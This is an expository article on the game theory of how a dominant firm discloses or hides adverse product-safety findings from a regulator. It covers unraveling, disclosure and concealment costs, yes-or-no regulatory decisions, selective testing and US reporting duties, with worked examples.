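# Strategic disclosure of adverse product findings to regulators by a dominant firm

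## The firm, the regulator and the bad finding

Strategic disclosure is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One party has information that another will act on, and chooses how much of it to reveal. Economists have used the idea to study what litigants tell judges, companies tell investors and sellers tell customers. It also applies to a manufacturer that discovers its product is more dangerous than the regulator believes, and to an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model (an ability that could enable severe harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks).

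An *adverse finding* is evidence of this sort that the firm has and the regulator does not yet have. A firm has a reason to withhold it because bad news about risk lowers demand and the price the firm can charge, as Polinsky and Shavell (2006) note in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Toyota and General Motors both hid safety defects from the US vehicle regulator, as Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang recount in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (2020). It is harder to explain why a firm would ever volunteer bad news, and why a legal duty to disclose it sometimes fails.

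### The order of moves

The models differ in detail but mostly follow one sequence.

1. The firm decides whether to test its product, and how thoroughly. Testing costs money.
2. The test turns up something or nothing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, copy the pattern of clinical trials, where a result can be positive, negative or inconclusive.
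3. A firm with a finding reports it or stays silent. A firm without one can only stay silent.
4. The regulator sees a report, or sees none, and revises its belief about the product.
5. The regulator acts on that belief: it permits the product, restricts it, investigates or orders a recall.
6. If the firm hid something, the truth may still come out, and the firm then pays for the hiding as well as for the danger.

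*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) has no decision to test, so findings simply arrive. The vehicle model of Cho and colleagues is closer to how a carmaker learns of possible defects. The firm receives a warning from its own inspections or from customer complaints, and the warning may be a false alarm. If the firm does not disclose the warning, the regulator still hears from drivers and may investigate later.

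The argument depends heavily on the third step. A firm can show a test result that it has, but it cannot prove that it has none. Kartik and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, which also lets an informed firm feign ignorance. The regulator therefore cannot distinguish such a firm from an ignorant one.

### Evidence and mere assertion

At that step, the firm reports *verifiable evidence*, which it can withhold but cannot forge, so the regulator believes whatever the firm shows. This is a strong assumption, and the papers defend it in slightly different ways. Dahm and colleagues argue that a drug company cannot fabricate all the evidence from a clinical trial. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a firm could publish its results and have a reputable independent body vouch for them. Kartik and colleagues argue that the threat of a large penalty deters firms from reporting false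 results.

A sensible regulator learns nothing from an assertion such as "Our product is safe", because a firm with a dangerous product would say it just as readily as a firm with a safe one. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, adding cheap talk changes nothing. The firm's real choice is between showing the evidence and showing nothing, and the rest of the problem is what the regulator infers when the firm shows nothing.

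### What silence is worth

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 new products and expects, from experience, that 80 of them are safe. The prior probability that a product is safe, *q*, is then 0.8. Suppose also that half of the firms have a conclusive finding about their own product, so the probability that a firm has a finding, *p*, is 0.5. Firms report good findings and withhold bad ones.

Of the 80 firms with safe products, 40 disclose proof of safety. Sixty firms stay silent: 40 with a safe product and no finding, 10 with a dangerous product and no finding, and 10 that know their product is dangerous and don't disclose it. When a firm says nothing, the regulator should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that the product is safe from 0.8 to 40/60, or two thirds.

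The regulator uses Bayes' rule to count the ways the silence could have come about and calculate the share in which the product is safe. That share, two thirds in this case, is the *silence belief*, the regulator's probability that the product is safe after the firm reports nothing.

The example assumed how the firms behave, so we need to check whether they would choose to behave that way. Suppose the regulator treats silence as ignorance and keeps its belief that the product is safe at 0.8. Firms with bad news will hide it, so 0.8 will be too high on average for silent firms, and the belief cannot last. Now suppose the regulator's belief after silence is two thirds. A firm with proof of safety will show it, because that raises the belief to one, and a firm with proof of danger will hide it, because showing it would lower the belief to zero. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that each firm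 does the best it can given what the regulator will believe, and the regulator's belief follows by Bayes' rule from what the firms do.

Real findings are seldom conclusive. Let *s* be the probability of safety that a finding implies, so a study that leaves a 70% chance that a drug is safe has *s* = 0.7. Kartik and colleagues show that the firm then reports every finding above a *disclosure threshold* and hides every finding below it. At the threshold, the firm is indifferent between reporting and silence. Reporting *s* moves the regulator's belief to *s*, while reporting nothing moves it to the silence belief, so the threshold equals the silence belief when reporting and hiding are both free.

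Suppose the regulator's prior is 0.8 and its belief if the firm stays silent is two thirds. A finding of 0.7 is adverse because it is worse than the prior. The firm still reports it, though no law requires it to, because silence would look even worse to the regulator.

### A regulator is not a customer

In much of this literature, the firm discloses to consumers, who can do little more than pay less or decline to buy if they grow suspicious. A regulator can do more. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) order a manufacturer to stop distributing a hazardous product, warn the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund the price. The CPSC must ordinarily hold a hearing first, but it can ask a court to halt distribution in the meantime. Other agencies can inspect factories, fine companies and withdraw a product's approval.

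The regulator also counts harms that buyers may ignore. A factory that buys a solvent cares about the solvent's price and its own workers, but perhaps not much about the river downstream. The duty to report chemical risks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers injury "to health or the environment", including injury to people who never bought the product. In the model of Cho and colleagues, the regulator maximises the welfare of society as a whole, including the manufacturer's profit. It therefore sometimes declines to investigate because an investigation would cost more than it saves.

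These powers change how the firm's profit, *V*, depends on the belief that its product is safe. *V* tends to rise smoothly with customers' belief, since a little more confidence sells a few more units, but it can drop sharply when a regulator's belief falls below a threshold. If the agency leaves a product alone whenever it thinks the product is at least 60% likely to be safe, a firm earns nearly as much at 61% as at 99% and loses almost everything at 59%. A firm well above the threshold therefore gains little by proving that its product is safe, while a firm whose finding would push the regulator's belief below the threshold has a strong incentive to hide it.

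### Why dominance matters

A *dominant firm* is the only seller of a product, or one large enough that the regulator depends mainly on it for information. The second condition matters more because a firm with many rivals can still meet it. Toyota, for example, has many rivals, but it receives the warranty claims that first point to a faulty part in its cars. More generally, firms often learn of safety problems long before the Commission does, according to the guidance on product reporting in Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*.

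When several firms sell much the same product, a regulator can compare their test results, and a rival may be glad to point out a danger. A regulator dealing with a single seller has only its own staff and complaints from users, and both are of limited help. Cho and colleagues quote a 2010 press report that the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, had 57 employees for about 35,000 complaints a year, or more than 600 each. A complaint also usually describes an accident rather than its cause.

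A dominant firm is also more likely to have something to report. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell model each firm as a monopolist. If many firms sold an identical product, one firm's research into its risks would benefit all the others, so each would be tempted to leave the testing to someone else. A monopolist keeps the benefit and so has more reason to test, which means that the firm most likely to know about a danger is often the one the regulator can least easily check.

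### Voluntary disclosure and the duty to report

Under voluntary disclosure the firm may say nothing and break no rule. A *duty to report* is a legal obligation to give the regulator certain findings, usually within a deadline. The main US duties cover these products:

- A vehicle manufacturer must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it bears on safety, under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015).
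- A drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of any adverse experience that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of receiving the information, according to the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (the eCFR is the online edition of federal regulations).
- A maker of medical devices has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA of a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or of a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again, under the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*.
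- A chemical company must immediately inform the EPA of information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk, and EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* puts the deadline at 30 calendar days in ordinary cases.
- A maker, importer, distributor or retailer of consumer products must report a potentially hazardous defect within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, whether or not anyone has come to harm, according to the CPSC.

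Some recent laws place comparable duties on AI developers.

The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline itself. For vehicles, that event is a determination by the manufacturer or the agency that the defect is related to safety, so a manufacturer can gain some time by reaching that conclusion slowly. The CPSC allows less delay. A firm that is unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate, but after ten working days the Commission will ordinarily presume that the firm knows whatever a diligent inquiry would have found. The device rule goes further and treats the manufacturer as knowing anything it could learn by testing the device.

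The EPA also accepts voluntary reports, which it classes separately as "For Your Information" submissions. Since 1977 it has received them from unions, academics, public interest groups and others who have no legal duty to report. Manufacturers submit them too, sometimes because they are unsure whether their evidence indicates a substantial risk.

Polinsky and Shavell reason that if every firm obeys a duty to disclose, a silent firm must have learned nothing, so its silence does not count against it. In the example of the hundred products, the ten firms that were hiding a danger now report it. Fifty firms remain silent, 40 of them with safe products, and the silence belief rises from two thirds back to 0.8. But if the regulator trusts firms to obey and does not enforce the duty, a firm that hides a danger while the others comply also benefits from the 0.8 belief. It therefore gains more from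 hiding than it did when disclosure was voluntary.

### All, some or none

The last two symbols describe enforcement, where *d* is the chance that someone detects a hidden danger and *F* is the fine that follows. A *disclosure cost* is whatever the firm loses by reporting a finding, such as lawyers' fees or a trade secret that rivals get to read. A *concealment cost* is whatever it loses by hiding one, including the fine and lost reputation. Kartik and colleagues point out that the firm's choice depends only on the difference between these two costs.

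Suppose that detection brings the finding itself to light, so that the regulator's belief falls to *s* just as if the firm had reported, and that the fine is the only cost of concealment. Reporting is then the better choice when

*d* × *F* > (1 − *d*) × [*V*(silence belief) − *V*(*s*)] + disclosure cost.

A firm does better by reporting a bad finding if the expected fine for hiding it exceeds the profit that hiding protects, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, plus the cost of reporting. The chances of detection used here are invented, and nobody outside a firm knows what chance it thinks it faces. If hiding protects $60 million of profit, reporting is free and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $540 million. If the chance of detection is one in two, the fine has to exceed only $60 million. In January 2015 NHTSA fined Honda $70 million for failing to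 report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine of that size outweighs only about $8 million of protected profit.

The inequality includes the regulator's belief about a firm that stays silent, and that belief depends on what the regulator expects firms to do. Combined with Bayes' rule, the inequality allows three outcomes.

The firm reports all its findings when the expected fine exceeds the gain from hiding even the worst of them. It also reports all, or all but the very worst, when *p* is close to 1 and reporting costs little, because a regulator who is sure that the firm knows something will read silence as bad news. Economists call this chain of inference unraveling.

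The firm reports only *some* findings when *p* is well below 1, so that the regulator may believe a silent firm has found nothing, and the expected fine is too small to offset the gain from hiding the worst ones. Under this *selective reporting*, the firm discloses favourable and mildly adverse findings and hides everything below its disclosure threshold.

The firm reports *none* when even the best news is not worth the cost of reporting. This is an ordinary case when the regulator steps in only if its belief that the product is safe falls below a threshold. Suppose the product is already on sale and the prior *q* is comfortably above that threshold. Proof of safety earns the firm nothing, so it does not report good news. Because firms with good news are silent too, silence carries no information and the regulator's belief stays at *q*. A firm with an adverse finding can then stay silent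 and keep selling, unless the expected fine is large enough to make it report.

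## When silence gives the bad news away and when it hides it

A firm may report all its findings even when no law requires it, because the regulator's distrust of silence forces it to disclose even bad news. This is called unraveling. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) applied the idea to bidders for a company's shares. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalised it to a monopolist selling a product whose quality buyers cannot see, and Paul Milgrom published a proof the same year.

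Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for a competitive market, where a good seller discloses its quality to set itself apart from bad sellers. He found it remarkable that a monopolist would do the same. A monopolist has no rivals, but buyers still wonder what it might be hiding, and a monopolist with a good product loses money if they suspect the worst.

### Unraveling step by step

In a simple example, a regulator knows that a firm has tested its product. The finding *s* can be 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, with equal probability. Reporting is free, and the firm's profit rises with the regulator's estimate of *s*.

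1. Suppose the firm stays silent whatever it finds. Silence then carries no information, and the regulator's belief is the average of the five values, 0.5. But a firm with a finding of 0.9 or 0.7 would do better by reporting it.
2. The regulator works this out. A silent firm must have found 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, so the belief after silence falls to 0.3. Now a firm with a finding of 0.5 prefers to report.
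3. A silent firm must therefore have found 0.3 or 0.1, and the belief falls to 0.2. A firm with 0.3 reports.
4. Only 0.1 is left. Silence reveals it as surely as a report would, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it.

The same reasoning works for any list of findings. If the firm stays silent, the regulator expects the average of the findings the firm would hide. If those findings differ, the best of them is above the average, so a firm that has it would rather report it. The firm can therefore hide only one finding, and it must be the worst on the list, because a firm with anything worse would also stay silent to pass for it.

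Grossman's formal proof takes a different route. A seller can always disclose its product's exact quality and be paid what the product is worth, so no seller has to accept less. If some types of seller got more, buyers would overpay on average, which buyers with correct expectations do not do. Each type therefore gets exactly what its product is worth, and a seller gains nothing by hiding a bad finding.

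The proof also covers vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller has boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples, and the labels must be true but can be imprecise. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. By the same logic, a regulator who hears that a part fails in "fewer than 50 cars per 100,000" should assume a figure very close to 50.

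To test his result in a hard case, Grossman assumed a seller that never meets the buyer again and has no reputation to protect, which gives it the strongest reason to mislead. He asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. Where his assumptions hold, the disclosure requirement adds nothing, because firms already disclose everything.

### Five conditions

The argument needs all of the following:

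- The regulator knows that the firm has a finding.
- The firm can prove what it found and cannot forge it.
- Reporting costs nothing.
- Profit rises with every increase in the regulator's belief.
- The regulator is sceptical enough to assume the worst about a silent firm.

Grossman offers a partial remedy when the second condition fails. How well a car is built is hard to describe or verify, but anyone can see when it breaks down. A seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead of evidence about quality, and buyers who care about risk will treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. A warranty helps less when the harm appears decades later or falls on people who never bought the product.

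In product safety, the first condition fails most often. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a regulator seldom knows whether a manufacturer has looked into a particular danger, let alone whether it found anything.

### A firm that may know nothing

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped this condition in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed his model in 1988. In their version, as in the example of the hundred products, the firm has a finding only with probability *p*, so a silent firm may have nothing to report.

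Suppose, for example, that *s* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the prior *q* is 0.5, and that the firm's profit *V* equals the regulator's belief. Let *t* be the disclosure threshold.

The regulator will see silence in two cases. With probability 1 − *p* the firm has no finding, and the product is then safe with probability 0.5. With probability *p* × *t* the firm has a finding below the threshold, and the average of those findings is *t*/2. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

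silence belief = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*].

With no costs on either side, *t* must equal the silence belief. Substituting *t* for the left-hand side and multiplying out gives

*p* *t*² + 2(1 − *p*) *t* − (1 − *p*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*.

| Chance that the firm has a finding (*p*) | Findings that an informed firm hides | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
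|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | worst 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | worst 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | worst 9% | 10% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the regulator is 99% sure that the firm has a finding, and nine out of ten silent firms are hiding something, yet firms still hide the worst 9% of what they find. Even a small chance that a silent firm has no finding lets firms hide a lot, because the threshold shrinks roughly with the square root of 1 − *p*. To get the hidden share down to 1%, the regulator would have to be about 99.99% sure that the firm had a finding.

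The regulator's belief after silence is correct on average across silent firms, but badly wrong about some products. At *p* = 0.5, the regulator gives every silent firm's product a 41% chance of being safe, even one whose actual chance is 5%. Firms that really have found nothing also lose, because the regulator lowers its estimate for their products from 50% to 41% to account for firms that are hiding bad findings.

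Kartik and colleagues show that the silence belief is lowest at this threshold. Hiding more would add findings better than the silence belief, and hiding less would remove findings worse than it, so either change would raise the average among silent firms. So at *p* = 0.5, a regulator with correct beliefs can't go below 41% after silence, whatever firms hide.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) proves that there is also only one such threshold. The regulator's belief, averaged over all firms, must equal the prior. If two different beliefs about silent firms were both possible, silent firms would do better under the higher one and no firm would do worse, so the average belief could not equal the prior in both cases.

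### What reporting costs and what hiding costs

So far disclosure and concealment have both been free. If either has a cost, the firm reports a finding when *s* minus the disclosure cost is at least the silence belief minus the concealment cost. In this example *V* equals the belief, so a cost of 0.2 is a fifth of the profit on a product known to be safe. At *p* = 0.5 the silence belief simplifies to (1 + *t*²) / [2(1 + *t*)], which makes the effect of each cost easy to calculate.

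Adding a concealment cost of 0.2, perhaps from the risk of a fine, makes the firm indifferent between disclosure and silence when *t* is 0.2 below the silence belief. The equation becomes *t*² + 2.4*t* − 0.6 = 0, and the hidden share falls from 41% to 23%. The firm now discloses findings between 0.23 and 0.41, the milder part of what it was hiding. It still hides the worst findings because it gains more than 0.2 by staying silent about them. An increase in bad news after penalties rise therefore doesn't mean that the regulator is seeing the most dangerous cases.

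When fewer firms hide bad findings, the silence belief rises from 0.41 to 0.43. This restores some of the temptation to hide, though only a little in this example.

When the concealment cost is 0.5, firms report everything. Silence then leaves the regulator's belief at the prior of 0.5, as it does under a duty that every firm obeys, so even a firm that is certain its product is dangerous cannot gain more than 0.5 by hiding the finding. In general, full reporting requires a concealment cost at least as large as the distance between the prior and the worst possible finding. That distance grows with the public's existing confidence in the product.

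A disclosure cost has the opposite effect. A cost of 0.05 changes the equation to *t*² + 1.9*t* − 1.1 = 0 and raises the hidden share from 41% to 47%. The same cost leads firms to hide the worst 10% of findings even when the regulator is certain that the firm has one (*p* = 1), a case that Jovanovic studied in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. At the threshold of 0.1, a firm would earn 0.05 either way, because reporting yields 0.1 − 0.05 and silence yields the average value of the hidden findings. If reporting costs 0.5 or more, no finding is worth reporting.

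Bertomeu and colleagues show that when very bad outcomes are common enough, a cost of reporting need not leave any bad news hidden, contrary to what economists often assume. In one of their examples, the average hidden finding is always at least one unit worse than the best hidden finding. A firm with the best one therefore gains at least one unit by reporting it, and will do so if reporting costs less than that. Something similar might apply to a product with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, since a firm with a merely bad finding has good reason to report it despite the cost if silence could mean catastrophe. But their example assumes that the firm is known to have a finding, which is often not the case for rare disasters.

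### Why firms volunteer some bad news

All these models predict that firms report everything above the threshold and nothing below it, but real firms don't behave this way. Bertomeu and colleagues study managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings per share, many of which are well below what analysts expected. A model with a single threshold cannot explain why one company announces a poor year while another with the same prospects says nothing.

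One explanation for why silence can hide bad news is that the cost of disclosure differs from firm to firm and outsiders cannot see it. One firm may have a trade secret to protect, while another expects a lawsuit if it keeps quiet. The cost can be negative, which means that disclosure benefits the firm even before anyone reacts to the news. Each firm reports when its finding minus its own cost is at least the finding outsiders would expect if it stayed silent, so each has its own threshold.

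This framework includes the earlier models as special cases. If the cost of reporting is always zero, the result is Grossman's unraveling. If it is the same positive amount for every firm, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, because a firm with nothing to report is in the same position as one whose cost of reporting is infinite. A legal duty that always binds corresponds to a cost of minus infinity.

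To see the effect in the uniform example, keep *p* at 0.5 and suppose that half of all firms employ an engineer who would expose a cover-up, causing the firm a loss of 0.5. The regulator can't tell which firms these are. Firms with such an engineer report everything they find, including proof that the product is dangerous. The others hide the worst 45% of their findings, up from 41% if no firm had such an engineer, because the firms that report everything make silence look more innocent.

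In this example, a regulator that receives some very bad reports can't conclude that firms are reporting all their bad news. Half of the firms with a finding of 0.1 report it and the other half conceal it, and the regulator doesn't know which firms are concealing it.

Bertomeu and colleagues estimate their model on 19,060 firm-years of earnings data. They measure news as the gap between actual earnings and analysts' prior consensus, in standard deviations of earnings. Their estimates imply that a company whose earnings match the consensus had issued a forecast about 34% of the time. The figure is 38% for earnings one standard deviation above the consensus and 30% for earnings one below. Good news makes disclosure only moderately more likely, partly because actual earnings are a noisy measure of what managers knew when they decided whether to issue a forecast.

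The estimated disclosure cost averages 1.77 standard deviations of earnings. It varies widely, with a standard deviation of 4.04, so it would be negative for about a third of the firm-years. A negative cost means that the company gains from disclosing in some way other than through the news itself.

The main estimates come from earnings forecasts, which are very different from reports of product dangers. They also assume that the cost of disclosure does not depend on how bad the news is, which is probably false for product safety. A manufacturer that reports a fatal defect can expect more lawsuits than one that reports a loose trim panel. Bertomeu and colleagues find that once they let the cost depend on the news, they can no longer get a single answer from the data. If disclosure costs most when the news is worst, firms will volunteer less of the worst news than the earnings data suggest.

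Their model also predicts that greater uncertainty about disclosure costs reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large. The mechanism is the same as in Dye's model. Anything that gives silence an innocent explanation, whether ignorance or an unusually high cost of reporting, makes it easier for a firm with bad news to stay silent.

### A regulator that answers yes or no

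The fourth condition, that profit rises with every increase in the belief, fails when the regulator makes a single decision to permit or forbid sale.

The findings are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a prior of 0.5. The regulator permits sale when its belief is at least 0.4, so it would permit sale on the prior alone. The product earns its full profit if it is on sale and nothing otherwise. Reporting is free, and the regulator knows that the firm has a finding (*p* = 1). If profit rose steadily with the belief, these conditions would produce complete unraveling.

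In this case, silence by every firm is an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by disclosing good news about a product that is already on sale. The regulator keeps its belief at 0.5 and permits every product, including the 40% that it would ban if it saw the findings.

In a second equilibrium, the regulator bans any product whose maker stays silent, so firms with a finding of 0.4 or better have to report to stay in business. Firms with findings below 0.4 stay silent. Their findings average 0.2, so the regulator is right to ban their products, and no dangerous product stays on the market. The firms, evidence and law are the same in both equilibria, which differ only in what everyone expects silence to mean.

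Economists' rules for choosing between equilibria give different answers here. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, uses a rule under which a firm tells the truth whenever it loses nothing by doing so. Jiang applies it to an audience whose response rises steadily with its belief, but it can also be tried on a regulator that makes a yes-or-no decision. Firms with findings above 0.4 lose nothing by reporting, so they report. Only firms with bad findings then stay silent, and the first equilibrium no longer holds.

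Bertomeu and colleagues ask whether firms could credibly propose that the regulator treat silence as no news. Suppose that reporting costs a little and the regulator currently punishes silence. Every firm would gain from the change. Firms with good findings would save the cost of reporting, and firms with bad findings would get their products back on sale. All of them would then stay silent, so the regulator would be right to infer nothing from silence. By this test, the equilibrium in which the regulator punishes silence collapses. The result depends on whether firms slightly prefer telling the truth or saving money, and most companies seem more likely to prefer saving money.

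To ensure that firms disclose, the regulator needs a rule that binds it in advance, such as a law under which permission lapses unless the firm submits its data. Announcing that it will ban products whose firms stay silent isn't enough. If all firms stay silent anyway, its best estimate for each product is 0.5, which is above its threshold for allowing sales, so carrying out the threat would mean banning products that it thinks should be on sale.

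All this assumed that the regulator was certain the firm had a finding. The regulator is worse off at *p* = 0.5. The earlier calculation showed that the regulator's belief after silence cannot then fall below 0.41, and the line is at 0.4, so silence always permits sale and the second equilibrium doesn't exist. At this line, silence becomes dangerous to the firm only if *p* is above 5/9 (about 0.56).

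A regulator does better when it has more than two possible responses. Suppose it also awards a valuable safety rating to products that it believes are at least 70% likely to be safe, and that *p* is 1 again. Firms can no longer all stay silent, because those with findings of 0.7 or more will report to get the rating. The remaining firms average at most 0.35, which is below the 0.4 needed to avoid a ban, so silence now leads to one. Firms between 0.4 and 0.7 then have to report as well, which exposes the most dangerous products, those below 0.4. Customers who pay more for safer products can have the same effect without any rating.

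The outcome is simpler if the regulator's prior belief is too low to allow sale. If the threshold for sale rises to 0.6, silence by every firm would leave the regulator's belief at 0.5 and every product off the market, so any firm with a finding of 0.6 or better must disclose it to sell. Firms with worse findings cannot sell whether they report or not, so the regulator may never learn how dangerous their unused products are.

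### Before approval and after it

These two cases correspond roughly to the two main ways of regulating a product. Under pre-market approval, as for new drugs, a firm cannot sell the product until it has shown enough evidence, so a silent firm earns nothing. Under post-market surveillance, the product is already on sale and remains so unless the regulator learns something that changes its mind.

A drug moves from the first system to the second on the day it is approved, and the company's incentives change with it. Until then the company needs the regulator's belief to rise, but after approval it mostly needs that belief not to fall, and saying nothing usually achieves that. Approval also makes silence safer, because a product that has passed the test enters the market with the regulator's belief well above the line.

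The value of *p* also changes after approval. An agency that requires particular trials before approval knows that the company has results from them, so a missing result is suspicious. After approval, the company may learn of a new danger from a doctor's letter or a cluster of complaints, and the agency has no way of knowing that the company has received them. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and the default favours the company. The US duties to report harm from drugs and medical devices apply at this stage, where voluntary disclosure is weakest.

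Pre-market approval can keep products off the market even when they are safe enough to sell. In the example with the line at 0.6 and *p* = 0.5, half of the firms have no finding and cannot sell. Two fifths of those firms would have qualified if they had known how safe their products were, so a fifth of all products stay off the market only for lack of evidence. Because firms cannot sell without a finding, they have a strong reason to test before approval. That reason no longer applies after approval, when a new finding can only confirm or threaten the permission they already have.

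### Whether people read silence correctly

The last condition was a sceptical regulator. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in a laboratory whether people are sceptical enough. Participants played a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information and a receiver had to act on what the sender disclosed. The researchers also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and receivers what they thought senders had withheld.

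Unraveling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, as both their actions and their stated beliefs showed.

The senders' beliefs help to explain why. How much a sender withheld was closely related to how that sender expected receivers to act. Senders expected receivers to be too trusting, and on average they were right, so they weren't failing to follow the theory's logic when they withheld information.

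Even a little trust from the regulator lets firms hide bad findings. In the uniform example with *p* = 1 and free reporting, a fully sceptical regulator would learn everything. If the regulator's belief after silence instead lies halfway between the prior of 0.5 and the correct average of the hidden findings, the threshold is the solution to *t* = 0.25 + *t*/4, and firms hide the worst third of their findings. If the regulator gives the prior a weight of only one tenth, firms still hide the worst 9%, the same share as with a perfectly rational regulator who thinks there is a 1% chance that the firm knows nothing.

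Professional regulators may be more sceptical of silence than laboratory participants, since suspicion is part of their job. But Jin and colleagues found that participants lacked scepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback, and feedback is scarce in product safety. A regulator usually learns what a silent firm knew only if the danger comes to light some other way.

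## What the firm can prove and what it can leave out

The analysis so far assumes that the firm has a single finding, which it either discloses in full or withholds. A real manufacturer has several kinds of information. It can prove some of what it knows exactly. Other evidence comes in pieces, such as several studies or years of complaints, and the firm chooses which pieces to show the regulator. It can only assert some of the other things it knows. If it has looked for a danger and found nothing, it normally cannot prove that either.

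Disclosure unravels when a firm can prove exactly what it found, which is probably rarer than the models suggest. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, acknowledge evidence that companies sometimes present a trial as better than it was. A regulator can correct for this if it has the full data, but often can't if it has only a summary.

### Picking the best of several tests

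*Some Economics of Clinical Trials* (Ottaviani, 2024) quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who described the problem of partial proof in 1843. Someone who hears the result of an analysis but not how many attempts came before it cannot judge whether the result is due to chance, and "unsuccessful tests usually leave no traces".

Suppose that a safe product passes a test 80% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. Before any test, the regulator gives the product a 0.5 chance of being safe. The firm runs the test *n* times, shows one pass if it has one, and hides everything else. The formulas in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) give a probability of at least one pass of 1 − 0.2ⁿ for a safe product and 1 − 0.8ⁿ for a dangerous one. If the regulator knows *n*, Bayes' rule gives the last two columns.

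| Tests run (*n*) | Safe products with at least one pass | Dangerous products with at least one pass | Belief if the firm shows a pass | Belief if it shows none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 0.53 | almost 0 |

Every pass in the table is genuine, but when the firm runs ten tests, a single pass is almost no evidence of safety, because nearly nine in ten dangerous products will pass at least one.

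The regulator usually doesn't know *n*. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), for example, the receiver sees an additional experiment only if the sender discloses its outcome, so it cannot tell how many there were. Suppose the regulator thinks the firm is equally likely to have run one test or ten. Seeing a pass then raises its belief that the product is safe to 0.62. If the firm ran only one test and passed, this uncertainty hurts it, because the regulator's belief would be 0.80 if it knew there was only one test. A firm that failed nine of ten tests can also reach 0.62 by disclosing its one pass, although the chance that its product is safe is about 1 in 65,000.

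When the regulator does know the number of tests, selection may do no harm. Ottaviani describes a result, from work with Di Tillio and Sørensen, that compares one random measurement with the best of several. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten readings is too favourable by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, but it varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single reading. A regulator that expects this bias can subtract it and get an estimate that is more precise than one unselected reading, though less informative than all ten. With exponential errors, where large errors in the firm's favour are more common, the best of ten varies about 24% more than a single reading, so selection makes the evidence worse.

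Sometimes the firm can choose when its record begins but cannot leave out individual results after that. In Jiang's main example, a hedge fund trades with its own money for a while before it opens to investors, who never learn when the trading started. The manager can cut off the early weeks but can't delete a bad week from the middle. In equilibrium the manager often starts the record earlier than the date that would make it look best, and so includes some poor weeks, because investors associate a very short record with managers who had a lot to cut. A carmaker that hands over complaints from "the last two years" may be in the same position. Some bad news in a record is therefore only weak evidence that the record is complete.

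### The cost of proving honesty

The firm that ran one test and passed could try to avoid suspicion by running more tests and showing every result. Henry (2009), in *Disclosure of research results*, studies the cost of doing so when a biased sender produces a series of results and can report them selectively. According to the summary in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), the sender decides in advance how much research to pay for, and Henry compares the cases where the receiver does and doesn't observe that decision.

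To illustrate the mechanism with the pass-or-fail test, suppose the firm's profit is $100 million times the regulator's belief, and each test costs $8 million. If the regulator could count the tests, this firm would run none. A pass would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 and a fail would lower it to 0.2. The two results are equally likely, so the firm would spend $8 million and, on average, gain nothing.

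Suppose instead that the regulator cannot count the tests and expects none. A firm that runs one and reports it only if the product passes earns $15 million more on average, so the regulator should expect at least one test. But if it expects one, a firm can run two and show the better result, which is worth an extra $9.6 million. If it expects two, a third test is worth $10.6 million, and if it expects three, a fourth is worth $8.6 million. A fifth test is worth only $6.8 million, less than it costs, so four is the smallest number of tests the regulator can correctly expect.

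The firm then runs four tests and shows all four results, because the regulator treats any missing result as a fail. It spends $32 million on the tests to avoid appearing to hide something. Its average profit before that cost is $50 million, the same as it would earn if it ran no tests and the regulator could see that it had run none.

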